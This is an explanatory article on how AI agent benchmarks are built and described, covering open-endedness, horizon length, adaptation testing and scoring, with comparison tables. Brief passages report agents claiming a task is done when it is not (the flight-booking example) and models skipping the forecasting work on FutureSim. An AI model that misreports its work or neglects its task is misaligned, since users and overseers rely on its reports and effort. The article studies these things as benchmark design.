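# Open-ended tasks, horizon length and adaptation testing in AI agent benchmarks

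## Agent benchmarks and three ways to describe them

An agent benchmark is a standardised test for AI systems that do jobs with many steps, such as repairing a program or running a simulated shop. Researchers use these tests to compare language models and track progress between releases. The jobs vary so widely that scores from two benchmarks rarely mean the same thing, so designers also describe their tests by general properties. Three of these are whether the system must decide for itself what to do, how long an attempt lasts, and whether the system can learn from one task to the next.

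### The parts of a benchmark

In this field, an agent is a language model that acts repeatedly in an environment through tools and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program called a harness, which holds the instructions, the tools and the loop that repeatedly calls the model. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest kind of agent as a loop in which the model repeatedly calls tools based on the task and what has happened so far. The harness sends the model its instructions and the recent history, and the model replies with a tool call, such as a command to open a file or send an email. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the history and sends everything back to the model for the next step.

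The same model can do well in one harness and poorly in another, so Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any test of "an agent" as a test of the harness and the model together. In a separate piece on long coding runs, Anthropic reports that harness design substantially affects results. But changing the harness doesn't always help. In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) had agents bet on a season of football matches. Claude Opus 4.6 lost money on average in their usual harness, and it still lost money when they moved it to Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming.

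The environment is whatever the agent can inspect and change, such as a folder of code, a set of phone apps or a simulated market. In many environments, nothing happens until the agent acts. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates a smartphone whose clock keeps running while the model generates its response, so a slow agent can miss a deadline. An action is one step the agent takes, but researchers have no common unit for counting actions. Some count tool calls, while others count game moves, turns or messages.

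A run is one attempt by one agent, from the starting state to the end. It may end because the agent has finished, used up its allowance of steps, or gone bankrupt. A grader, which can be a program, another language model or a person, then turns the run into a score. Many graders check the state of the environment and ignore what the agent claims about it. In Anthropic's example, an agent may announce that it has booked a flight, but it succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. Models also behave differently from one run to the next, so researchers usually repeat the test. Even then, an average score can hide unreliability, because an agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

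Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can process at once. A run of thousands of steps produces more text than fits in this window, so some harnesses drop the oldest part of the history and others replace it with a summary, which developers call compaction. Backlund and Petersson's harness passed only the most recent 30,000 tokens to the model at each step, so the model had no access to anything older unless the agent had written it down.

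For that reason many harnesses include external memory. Backlund and Petersson supplied a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries and a searchable database. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) gives the agents in its forecasting benchmark a folder of notes that persists from one simulated day to the next, and describes file-based memory as the current approach for leading agents. An agent may still make poor use of its notes. In the Vending-Bench runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries into its scratchpad and never looked them up.

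Designers also decide what carries over between tasks. If they wipe both the notes and the environment after each task (a reset), the agent can't benefit from what it did before.

### A bug to fix and a business to run

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was for some time the standard test of coding agents. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. Each problem comes from a real bug report or request in an open-source Python project. The agent receives the text of the report and the code from before the fix, and must change the code to resolve the problem. The grader then runs two sets of tests the agent has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while the other checks that everything else still works. The agent must pass every test in both sets.

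One of the problems concerns a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p, where the two sides must leave the same remainder when divided by p. The function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The agent has to find the function, work out where the missing check belongs and write it. It has some freedom in how to do this, but the task is fully specified, meaning that somebody has set the goal and the success test in advance.

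A task's tests don't always match its stated goal. The hidden tests for this problem also cover two bugs that the description leaves out, so models often made the requested fix and still failed. OpenAI commissioned a review of 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently, and the reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken. "Fully specified" is best read as a description of how designers set up a task, whether or not they did it well.

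In Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, the agent runs a simulated vending machine. In the original version, it starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It looks for wholesalers with a search engine, emails them to ask what they sell, places orders and waits some days for delivery. Then it instructs a second agent, which stands in for a human worker, to fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each tool call advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. Customers buy less when prices are too high, and sales vary with the weekday, month and weather.

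The current version, Vending-Bench 2, covers a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's page on *Vending-Bench 2*, it adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds, and the score is the agent's money balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. There is no pass mark. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

In *Vending-Bench*, nobody tells the agent what to do each day. Petersson (2026), in a talk on the benchmark, lists finding suppliers, negotiating with them, judging demand and setting prices among the agent's jobs, and points out that these decisions have to fit together over time. For example, a cheap order is a mistake if the goods don't sell. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) contrasts its task with the usual short one, in which the agent gets a clear goal, acts for a short time and soon learns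 how it did. The agent in *CEO-Bench* runs a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million in cash and no customers. Research takes days or weeks to produce benefits, and a mistake may only show up later, when customers leave.

The length of a run and the agent's freedom to decide what to do are separate properties, and a description of a benchmark needs to give both. In the two examples, the defined task is short and the open one is long, but defined tasks can also be long. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) mentions coding benchmarks with single tasks of up to 20 hours, while most runs of the original Vending-Bench took between five and ten hours of real time. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) lists a benchmark, EdgeBench, in which an agent learns from one environment for 12 to 72 hours, but groups it with the fixed-goal tests because the run ends once the agent has met its goal.

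### FutureSim's comparison table

Goel and colleagues did this in May 2026, in a table that compares FutureSim with ten other benchmarks. FutureSim itself replays three months of news, day by day, to agents that forecast world events. An appendix to the paper defines three of the table's columns:

- **Open-ended.** A benchmark gets this mark if "the agent must decide what to do", as opposed to receiving one fully defined task. The mark concerns the choice of what to work on. A coding agent that is free to fix a bug in several ways would not earn it for that reason.
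- **Tests adaptation.** This mark goes to benchmarks that "can benefit from sequentially learning across tasks". The wording is loose, since it is presumably the agent that benefits. It also requires only that learning could help, so a benchmark can have the mark even if nobody has measured how much agents learn on it.
- **Horizon length.** This is the largest number of actions in any single run by a model, as far as the original paper reports one. It describes the longest run, which may be far from a typical one: on FutureSim, models made anywhere from 500 to over 4,000 tool calls, and the entry is 4,000.

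The benchmarks in the table cover several areas. Gaia2 consists of errands on the simulated phone, such as adding a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger. For τ³-Bench, the table cites *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), in which agents handle customer support for a financial company and must search through about 700 internal documents. ARC-AGI-3 and BALROG use games. SWE-EVO is a coding benchmark based on how real software changed over time. In KellyBench, the agent bets throughout the 2023–24 English Premier League season, updating its predictions as results come in.

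The remaining three test forecasting. In ForecastBench and Prophet Arena, models answer questions about future events. In PredictionArena, agents trade on live prediction markets, where people bet real money on such questions.

| Benchmark | Open-ended | Tests adaptation | Horizon length (actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2 | No | No | 25 |
| τ³-Bench | No | No | 33 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | Yes | 7,800 |
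| BALROG | Yes | Yes | 100,000 |
| SWE-EVO | No | Yes | Not reported |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Yes | Yes | 6,000 |
| KellyBench | Yes | Yes | 1,000 |
| ForecastBench | No | No | 1 |
| Prophet Arena | No | No | 1 |
| PredictionArena | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| FutureSim | Yes | Yes | 4,000 |

Six of the eleven benchmarks count as both open-ended and testing adaptation, and four count as neither. The two labels mean different things, but in this sample they differ only for SWE-EVO, which counts as testing adaptation but not as open-ended.

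Horizon length splits the table along almost the same line. The benchmarks with neither mark have runs of at most 33 actions, and the open-ended ones with a reported figure start at 1,000. This makes it hard to explain differences in scores. Suppose a model does well on Gaia2 and badly on KellyBench. The trouble could lie in having to choose what to do, in the length of the run or in a failure to learn along the way, and the table can't help a reader decide, because all three change together between the two rows. (So does the subject matter, of course.)

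Part of the overlap may come from how the authors chose the rows, since they built the table to compare their own benchmark, FutureSim, with related ones. The original table has two more columns, for reasoning about the real world and for reproducibility, and FutureSim is the only row with a yes in all four yes-or-no columns. Such a comparison is normal in a paper that introduces a benchmark, but the eleven rows are not a survey of the field.

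The definitions allow other combinations. A designer could give an agent one open assignment, such as running a shop for a day, and wipe its memory afterwards. The agent would have to decide what to do, but it would have no later task in which to use what it had learned. *Multi-step SWE*, which appeared in November 2026, arguably joins SWE-EVO in testing adaptation without open-endedness. In each of its 69 tasks, an agent works through 5 to 15 requests on one codebase. Each request is complete in itself and has its own automatic check, so the agent never has to decide what to work on. But from the second request onward, it builds on code that it wrote or changed, and what it learned from earlier requests could plausibly help with later ones.

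## What makes a task open-ended

In Goel and colleagues' table, "open-ended" refers to the choice of what to work on. Other researchers use the word for unstated goals, scores without an upper limit, incomplete instructions, and systems that keep producing surprises. A benchmark can be open-ended in only one of these senses, so two papers about "open-ended tasks" may be about quite different things.

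### Five meanings that come apart

FutureSim is open-ended because the agent chooses what to work on and when. It starts with 330 forecasting questions, and the environment itself provides only two actions, submitting a forecast and moving on to the next day. An agent can spend a simulated week on one question and ignore another. The goal is still explicit, because the instructions give the scoring rule, and there is a best possible score. A question earns 1 for a fully confident correct forecast, 0 for no forecast and −1 for full confidence in a wrong answer.

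In other benchmarks the agent has to work out the goal. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2024) tests agents on six games, and one of them, Baba Is AI, is a partial example. The player pushes word blocks around a grid, and the words form the rules of the puzzle. According to the prompt, the player usually wins by reaching an object defined as "win", but can also change which object that is. In one puzzle the agent has to break up the rule "wall is stop", assemble the rule "door is win" and walk to the green door. The example is only partial because each run is a single puzzle scored either 0 or 100, so the agent can't choose between tasks or do better than solve the one it gets.

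AlgoTune has neither of these features. Agents receive a program for a numerical calculation and must make it run faster. The assignment is single and explicit, but the score rises with the speedup and has no fixed maximum. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) found in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that 70.6% of the AlgoTune runs they analysed beat the benchmark's reference.

Instructions can also leave out details that matter. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took an office task in which the agent must calculate each employee's earnings from an attendance file and a list of pay rates, then save them in a payroll spreadsheet. It deleted only the words about the calculation. The person who set the task still wants the same spreadsheet, so the agent has less information but no more freedom to choose what to produce.

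An older meaning comes from research on artificial life and evolution, where "open-ended" describes a process that keeps producing novelty. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, gave it a formal definition. They imagine an observer who watches a system produce a series of things (they call them artifacts) and learns to predict what will come. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after watching up to time t, and let E stand for the average over chance. An open-ended system has two properties:

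- It is novel: whichever future artifact T one picks, some later artifact T′ is harder to predict, so E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- It is learnable: watching for longer, up to t′ instead of t, makes any given future artifact easier to predict, so E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A television showing random noise fails the novelty condition, because nothing new is left once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels isn't learnable, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

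One of their examples is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. The artifacts are the successive versions of the program during training, which kept finding winning moves that professionals would rarely have played but could learn from. Go has fixed rules, one goal and a plain win or loss, so AlphaGo is open-ended in this sense even though its task is closed in the other four senses. The definition describes a system that keeps developing, as seen by a particular observer, while the label in a benchmark table describes the assignment an agent receives.

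### Hard cases for the label

KellyBench has a "yes" in the open-ended column, although its objective is exact. After each matchday the agent earns the change in the logarithm of its bankroll, so its total for the season is log(final bankroll ÷ starting bankroll). The agent also can't choose when to bet, because the matchdays come in a fixed order and it must place at least one bet on each, even if only for a penny. Grady and colleagues also tell it to bet by a systematic rule, not on intuition, and warn that they will ban it otherwise.

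The agent decides how to make money, including which match and player statistics to use, what kind of prediction model to build, when to rebuild it and how much to stake. In one run, GPT-5.4 made about 160 tool calls to build a model before its first bet, concluded that the model couldn't beat the bookmakers' odds, and then placed one-penny bets on 60% of the matchdays. Grady and colleagues contrast this with a task from Terminal-Bench (a set of command-line jobs) that requires the agent to implement a statistical method as described in a specified 1992 paper.

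So KellyBench qualifies as open-ended only if choosing a method counts as deciding what to do. That seems fair here, because the agent has to set itself a long series of smaller tasks. But an agent fixing a bug also chooses its method, and Goel and colleagues' definition has no threshold for how much freedom of method is enough.

BALROG gets a single yes for six very different games. In BabyAI, the agent moves around a grid to complete a mission such as opening the yellow door, and the prompt lists all six actions it can take. A mission takes around ten turns. The task is fully specified, so on its own it should get a no. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, the prompt lists 22 achievements, from collecting wood to collecting a diamond, and the agent decides what to attempt next while keeping itself fed and rested. NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master, leaves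 even more for the player to decide.

BALROG's average score is a poor measure of open-ended play because much of it comes from BabyAI, the game that leaves the agent the least to decide. In the original tests, GPT-4o made 32% progress on average across the six games. It scored 78% on BabyAI and 33% on Crafter, while no model got beyond 1.5% on NetHack.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which is not in the table, has the phrase "open-ended tasks" in its full title. It contains 369 tasks on a virtual computer, such as deleting the cookies that Amazon has left in a browser. Each has an instruction, a prepared starting state and its own checking script. Xie, Zhang and colleagues call the tasks open-ended because they can involve any application. This is another meaning of the term, and it describes the collection rather than any single task. Each task is closed by Goel and colleagues'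 definition, even though its script checks only the result and the agent can reach it by any route.

### A matter of degree

How much an agent must decide for itself is a matter of degree, unlike yes-or-no questions such as whether a benchmark's score has a maximum. An experiment on KellyBench comes close to showing this directly. Grady and colleagues had asked people with experience at betting funds to write a 52-point marking scheme for strategies, covering, for example, how to size bets and how to treat newly promoted teams. In three extra runs, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 this scheme at the start. The league, data and objective stayed the same, but the agent had expert advice on what to do.

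Its strategies earned 55.0% of the available points, up from 29.5%, and it lost 0.7% of its money on average, compared with 11.2% in the five main runs. Grady and colleagues write that the change "removes the open-endedness of the task", but "reduces" would be more accurate, since the agent followed only part of the advice and still had to turn it into working code. The improvement in returns is uncertain because there were only three runs, and the five main runs of the same model ranged from a loss of 44.7% to a profit of 21.5%. The higher score is also partly explained by the agent working from the list used to mark it. Still, the experiment shows that designers can change how open-ended a benchmark is by changing the instructions alone.

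A harness can have the same effect. Goel and colleagues built a second harness for FutureSim that recommends a daily routine: look through the open questions, pick those most worth updating, search for evidence, submit forecasts and update the notes before moving on. An agent with this routine has fewer decisions to make than one without it, although the table's "yes" for FutureSim covers both.

A reader can learn more than the label conveys by putting a few questions to any benchmark:

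- Does the agent decide only how to do a given job, or also which jobs to do and when? How much of the procedure do the prompt and harness supply?
- Do the instructions state the goal and the way of scoring?
- Can a run score higher than the designers' own solution?
- Would a competent person have to ask something before starting, and does anybody have the answer?
- Do these answers hold for every task in the benchmark, or only for some?

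Here is how some of the examples so far compare on three of these points. For OSWorld, BabyAI and Crafter, the comparison refers to a single run.

| Benchmark or game | Agent chooses what to work on | Goal stated | Score has a maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | No | Yes | Yes |
| BabyAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Baba Is AI | No | Partly | Yes |
| AlgoTune | No | Yes | No |
| Crafter | Partly | Yes | Yes |
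| KellyBench | Partly | Yes | No |
| FutureSim | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Deleting details from well-specified tasks

The LHAW experiment isolates the effect of missing details. Pu and colleagues at the data company Scale AI began with tasks from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests how agents use a wide range of software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software firm, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of coding problems. The researchers kept tasks that current models handled reasonably well with full instructions, so that later failures would point to the missing information rather than to general weakness.

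A language model then split each prompt into pieces of information and sorted them into four kinds: the goal (what to produce), constraints (such as a threshold or a method), inputs (which file or database to use) and context (such as the meaning of in-house jargon). It also rated how much losing each piece would harm the result and how easily an agent could guess it. The researchers deleted one or two pieces at a time, prioritizing those that were important and hard to guess.

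Next, the researchers ran agents several times on each altered task and sorted the tasks by whether every attempt failed, the outcome varied, or the agents reliably filled the gap themselves. Some deletions produced a different but complete task. Without the age range, for example, "find all users between 18 and 34" becomes "find all users". If all attempts reached the same result and a language model judged that it satisfied the shortened prompt, the researchers discarded the variant. On TheAgentCompany, this removed 18 of 233 candidates.

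The final set has 285 variants. Each agent attempted each variant three times and passed if at least one attempt succeeded. The researchers then repeated the test, this time letting the agent question a simulated user. This user was another language model that had the original instructions. It answered questions about the deleted details and otherwise told the agent to use its best judgement. The table gives average pass rates for five models (four on SWE-Bench Pro).

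| Source of tasks | Variants | Full instructions | Details missing | Details missing, user available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 100 | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 85 | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 91% | 73% | 79% |

The size of the drop depends heavily on how Pu and colleagues chose the variants. They chose the mixture so that every sorting attempt had failed on half of the MCP-Atlas variants and 31% of the SWE-Bench Pro variants. The scores with full instructions are high because the researchers had screened the original tasks for success. The figures therefore can't show how often missing details make agents fail in ordinary use, or that coding agents cope with them better than office agents. The effect of adding a user is easier to interpret, because both conditions use the same variants.

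Access to a user helped only when the agent asked questions. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of its attempts, and its pass rate rose from 69% without a user to 91% with one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of its attempts and stayed at 79%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked and its pass rate fell by one point. But when a language model reviewed the MCP-Atlas attempts in which agents had asked questions, it found unnecessary ones in 38% of GPT-5.2's attempts.

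Agents also responded to how disruptive an interruption seemed. When the prompt described the user as a busy executive whom the agent should disturb only to avoid a factual failure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions over 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas, down from 186. Its average score for partial progress was 16.7 points higher than with no user, compared with 23.3 points higher under the normal prompt.

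In all these tasks, somebody has the information that the agent lacks, and the grader still checks for the original result. The ideal agent notices the gap, asks about it and delivers what the user wanted. Choosing what to work on is a different problem. A KellyBench agent already has complete instructions. Expert advice, like that in the marking scheme, would improve its chances without changing what counts as success. In LHAW, a deleted file name or threshold is part of what counts as success. The filter for new tasks sharpens this difference by removing cases in which an agent could reasonably settle on a different goal.

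### The case for full specification

LHAW depends on fully specified tasks, since researchers can measure the effect of a missing detail only by comparison with a version of the task that includes it. Full specification also makes grading simple, because designers can write a script that marks thousands of runs without a human judge. OSWorld can also restore its virtual computer to the same starting state for every agent, so other researchers can repeat a test under the same conditions.

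KellyBench shows that designers can sometimes give an agent more freedom and keep these advantages. Its objective is a formula and it replays a recorded season, so grading is automatic and every agent faces the same matches. But a bad result is usually much harder to explain than a failure to delete a browser cookie. An agent that loses money may have built a poor model, staked too much or misused its tools, but it also had to overcome a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%, and it lacked data that professional bettors have. Grady and colleagues needed expert marking, simpler betting strategies for comparison and a close reading of the runs to argue that the agents were at fault. A run with a model like GPT-5.4 cost about $2,000, and that model's five runs ranged from a 32.9% loss to a 34.1% profit.

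The main objection to fully specifying a task is that it limits what a benchmark can measure. If the designers must write down the right answer, an agent can at best match it, and once all the leading agents match it, the benchmark can't rank them. The usual response is to publish a harder benchmark, but its results can't be compared with earlier ones. Dong and colleagues examined 57 model cards, the documents that AI companies publish with new models, and found that only a third of the agent results in a card were comparable with those for the same company's previous flagship model.

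They argue that much of this saturation comes from the scoring rather than the tasks. Most agent benchmarks reduce a run to pass or fail, so an agent that barely meets the standard gets the same mark as one that far exceeds it. To test this, they rescored existing runs from eight benchmarks. To measure how finely each scoring method could rank agents, they counted tiers, which are groups of agents whose results can't be statistically distinguished.

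The clearest result comes from ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which entrants look for the best solution they can find. Its official score divides the top ten models into three tiers. Dong and colleagues rescored the same runs as pass or fail, with the median human contestant as the pass mark. Five models passed 39 of the 40 problems, and the top ten fell into a single tier, even though nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human. Adding partial credit for runs below the pass mark made no difference, but adding credit for the margin above it restored all three tiers.

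Raising the pass mark was a poor substitute. With the contest winner as the standard, the top ten newer models split into two tiers, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every problem. A single pass mark separates agents whose ability is close to it but gives little information about the others.

Dong and colleagues propose a graded score instead. Let J be the quantity that a task measures, such as speed, with J_base for a weak baseline and J_ref for a strong reference solution. A valid run scores

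log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3, and an invalid run scores 0. Suppose the reference makes a program twice as fast as the baseline. An agent that also doubles the speed gets 1, one that makes it four times as fast gets 2, and anything from eight times upwards gets 3. The logarithm gives equal credit for each doubling, and the upper limit stops a single task from dominating the average.

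The benefits of this score were uneven across the five benchmarks for which the researchers had suitable data. Compared with pass/fail, the graded score produced more tiers on ALE-Bench and AlgoTune, the same number on SWE-fficiency, which like AlgoTune is about speeding up code, and one fewer on MLE-bench, which uses data-science competitions. The comparison was impossible for the fifth, a set of tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, because the released scores stopped at the reference. Extra credit above the pass mark helped mainly where the top agents had already reached that mark, and the strongest evidence comes from one benchmark.

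SWE-bench Verified has a different problem, which is that the gaps between neighbouring agents at the top of its ranking are small enough to be noise. In September 2026 its top ten agents were within 3.6 percentage points of one another and formed a single tier, although even together they had solved only 91% of the problems. Neighbours in the ranking were usually 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, but stricter tests rejected 17.7% of a typical leading agent's passing fixes. Correcting the results reversed the order of 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs, about as many as deleting the same share of passes at random. A graded score is no obvious solution, because a bug fix has no natural quantity like speed to measure.

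In 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, the test measures a quantity, such as the running time of a database query, but reports only whether it meets a threshold. Dong and colleagues reran 13 of these tasks with four models and recorded the measurements. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed equally often. On one task that all three passed every time, Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times as fast, while the other two typically made it 1.3 times as fast. With only three attempts per task, the evidence for an overall ranking was weak, but the differences on single tasks were large.

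These results partly answer the objection. "Make this query faster" is a fully specified task, yet its scoring can reward solutions better than any the designers know. Grading against a fixed standard caps the score, and designers can often remove that cap without giving the agent more choice about what to do.

However, better scoring can't show how an agent would use that choice. In early runs on FutureSim, DeepSeek and Qwen models submitted forecasts on the first day and then skipped through the remaining days, until Goel and colleagues added prompts encouraging them to update. Even with these prompts, Qwen3.6 Plus made forecasts for only 36.7% of the questions, while every other model covered all of them. A benchmark that presented each question separately and required an answer would have hidden this neglect, no matter how finely it graded the forecasts.

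## Horizon figures in published comparison tables

Goel and colleagues define the horizon in FutureSim's table as the most actions reported for a single run, but some entries don't follow this rule, and those that do count different things as an action. The numbers are therefore less exact than they look beside the table's two yes-or-no columns. They can separate benchmarks with a few dozen actions from those with thousands, but they're a poor guide to the order within either group.

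### Checking the entries

| Benchmark | Entry | What the number appears to be |
|---|---|---|
| FutureSim | 4,000 | Tool calls by the most active model, rounded |
| KellyBench | 1,000 | Tool calls, top of a range of 500 to 1,000 |
| Vending-Bench 2 | 6,000 | Messages, top of a range of 3,000 to 6,000 |
| BALROG | 100,000 | Turns needed to complete one of its six games |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7,800 | Unclear |
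| Gaia2 | 25 | Close to an average; the limit is 200 steps |
| τ³-Bench | 33 | No unit given |
| ForecastBench, Prophet Arena | 1 | One forecast per question |
| SWE-EVO | Not reported | No more than 100, because of a limit |
| PredictionArena | Not reported | No figure |

The entries for FutureSim and KellyBench are the easiest to accept. GPT 5.5, running in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, was the most active model on FutureSim. Goel and colleagues report 3,700 turns for it in one place and around 4,000 actions in another. The longest runs had over 4,000 tool calls, so the true maximum is slightly above the table's entry. On KellyBench, agents made between 500 and 1,000 tool calls per run, and the table lists the upper figure.

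The entry for BALROG is Paglieri and colleagues' estimate of how many turns it takes to complete each game, to the nearest power of ten, not the length of a model's run. They give 10 for BabyAI, 100 for TextWorld, Baba Is AI and MiniHack (a set of small tasks built from NetHack), 1,000 for Crafter, and 10,000 to 100,000 for NetHack. No model in their tests came close to completing NetHack. The best run reached the third level of the dungeon, and agents often climbed the stairs out of the first level, which ends the game at once.

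Paglieri and colleagues don't report how many actions their agents took. A default configuration for BALROG stops a NetHack run at 100,000 steps, or earlier if 150 steps pass without progress, so the number in the table is also a limit on run length. Epoch AI's page on BALROG describes runs of dozens of steps in BabyAI and potentially thousands in NetHack. If that's right, the table overstates BALROG's longest runs by a factor of ten or more. The table entry also represents only the longest game. In TextWorld, where the player explores rooms and handles objects through text commands, the prompt allows 80 steps.

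The figure of 7,800 for ARC-AGI-3 is harder to trace. The benchmark consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, each divided into levels, and the player must discover both the rules and the goal. The number does not appear in the text of the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which also describes a limit that makes such a long run in one game unlikely. For the official leaderboard, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions on a level as a human takes on average. An agent could therefore reach 7,800 actions in one game only if people needed about 1,560. The human testers had at most 30 minutes per game, so they would have had to make almost one move per second throughout.

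A total over many games is more plausible. The foundation tests leading models on 55 games that it keeps off the public web, and 7,800 actions over 55 games is about 142 per game. The figure may also come from the foundation's website, where ARC Prize's *Task wa30*, the page for one of the public games, lists the number of actions in each published model run. If 7,800 is a total, the "run" is a series of unrelated games and shouldn't be listed beside a single football season on KellyBench.

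Gaia2's entry of 25 looks like the length of a typical run, since the benchmark allows 200 steps and another published comparison gives its average as 22.5. Goel and colleagues enter "not reported" for SWE-EVO, but its evaluation stopped agents after 100 iterations or calls. That limit places SWE-EVO well below KellyBench, even without an exact maximum.

It also changes the pattern in the table, because the one benchmark that tests adaptation without being open-ended has relatively short runs. In these eleven rows, long runs are more closely associated with open-endedness than with adaptation. One row is weak evidence, but it shows that designers can let an agent learn across tasks without giving it thousands of actions.

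The entries of 1 depend on where a run begins and ends. Goel and colleagues treat each forecast in ForecastBench and Prophet Arena as a separate run, although elsewhere in the paper they describe Prophet Arena as live trading, which would normally take more than one action. FutureSim puts all 330 of its questions into one run of 4,000 actions, or about 12 per question. The gap between 1 and 4,000 therefore comes partly from how much work the agent does on each question and partly from how many questions the designers put in a run.

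### Messages, turns, tool calls and game moves

Suppose the agent in Vending-Bench checks its email. The model replies with a tool call that opens the inbox, and the harness sends back the emails. This is one turn (one reply from the model), one tool call and two messages, one in each direction. If the same reply also includes a tool call to check the bank balance, there is still one turn but two tool calls. The number of messages then depends on whether the harness returns the two results together or separately.

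Andon Labs gives the length of a Vending-Bench 2 run as 3,000 to 6,000 messages, while a slide from Petersson's 2026 talk gives about 2,000 turns. These figures are compatible if a turn is two messages, which makes a run 1,500 to 3,000 turns long. The table's entry of 6,000 would then be about double the number of turns. FutureSim's 3,700 turns would exceed even the upper estimate for Vending-Bench 2, although the table ranks Vending-Bench 2 as longer.

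The definition of an action can make an even bigger difference. *ARC-AGI-3* counts only inputs that affect the state of the game, not tool calls, reasoning or retries inside the model. If an agent wrote a program to analyse the board, ran it ten times and then pressed one key, its action count would rise by one.

By that definition, only submitting a forecast and moving to the next day would count as actions on FutureSim. Each forecast covers one question, so an agent that answered all 330 questions once and stepped through the roughly 90 simulated days would take about 420 actions. GPT 5.5 would have a higher total because it revised its forecasts, but its news searches and file operations would no longer count. Converting the published 4,000 into this unit would require the logs, which would show how many calls of each kind the agent made.

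In games, the number of commands an agent sends can also differ from the number of turns that pass. A NetHack agent can cross many squares with the single command "far east". It must also send "more" whenever a long message continues on another screen, which uses up a command without moving anyone. If a model asks for an invalid action, Paglieri and colleagues' harness uses the step on a default action, such as doing nothing, and continues the run. An agent that often misformats its commands will therefore make less progress over the same number of steps.

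A count of game moves suits a benchmark that measures how much an agent has to try before it understands the rules, while a count of model turns is more useful for estimating what a run will cost. A table that puts both counts in one column headed "actions" is misleading because they aren't directly comparable.

### How the agent affects the length

The most actions in any run is partly a measure of waste. An agent that repeats itself or wanders around takes longer, and under Goel and colleagues' rule the longest run sets the entry for the whole benchmark. An early contest shows how far this can go. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes a 30-day competition in which developers entered agents for an early version of the games. The score compares the number of actions an agent needs on each level with the number people need. These are four of the leading entries:

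| Entry | Total actions | Levels completed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore It Till You Solve It | 278,158 | 12 | 3.64% |
| StochasticGoose | 255,964 | 18 | 12.58% |
| Fluxonian | 11,890 | 5 | 8.04% |
| Tomas Engine | 79 | 1 | 3.70% |

The largest action total is about 3,500 times the smallest. Tomas Engine crashed often, which explains its tiny total, but the other entries also differ greatly. The top two entries used guided random search. In one game, StochasticGoose made nearly 350 clicks without any result before it learned which parts of the screen responded. Fluxonian, which used a language model, completed fewer levels but scored more than twice as much as the entry with the most actions.

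The games themselves put no useful limit on the step count. While building the final version, the foundation ran random players for up to 1,000,000 steps to check that nobody could win by luck on any level after the introductory one. Goel and colleagues' rule rightly excludes these tests because a random player isn't a language model, but the tests show that the maximum step count for such a game depends on the player and on when somebody stops the run.

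More capable agents have since made these runs shorter. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline, which is the median among people who completed the level. If a table lists this model's longest run, ARC-AGI-3 will seem to have a shorter horizon than it did with a less efficient model, although the games haven't changed.

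On FutureSim, GPT 5.5 took the most actions and had the best forecasts, while Qwen3.6 Plus took the fewest and did worst. But the number of actions didn't reliably indicate quality, since Claude Opus 4.6 performed much better than DeepSeek V4 Pro with a similar number. GPT 5.5 also made many more tool calls at high reasoning effort, which lets the model generate more text before acting, than at lower settings. A large number in a comparison table may therefore come from aimless clicking or from careful research, depending on the row.

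The maximum also depends on chance. Each additional run could set a new maximum, so a benchmark that its designers ran many times will tend to have a higher entry than one they ran once. For FutureSim, Goel and colleagues ran five models three times each. An average doesn't tend to grow with more runs, which is a good reason to report it alongside the maximum.

### Averages, limits, tokens and time

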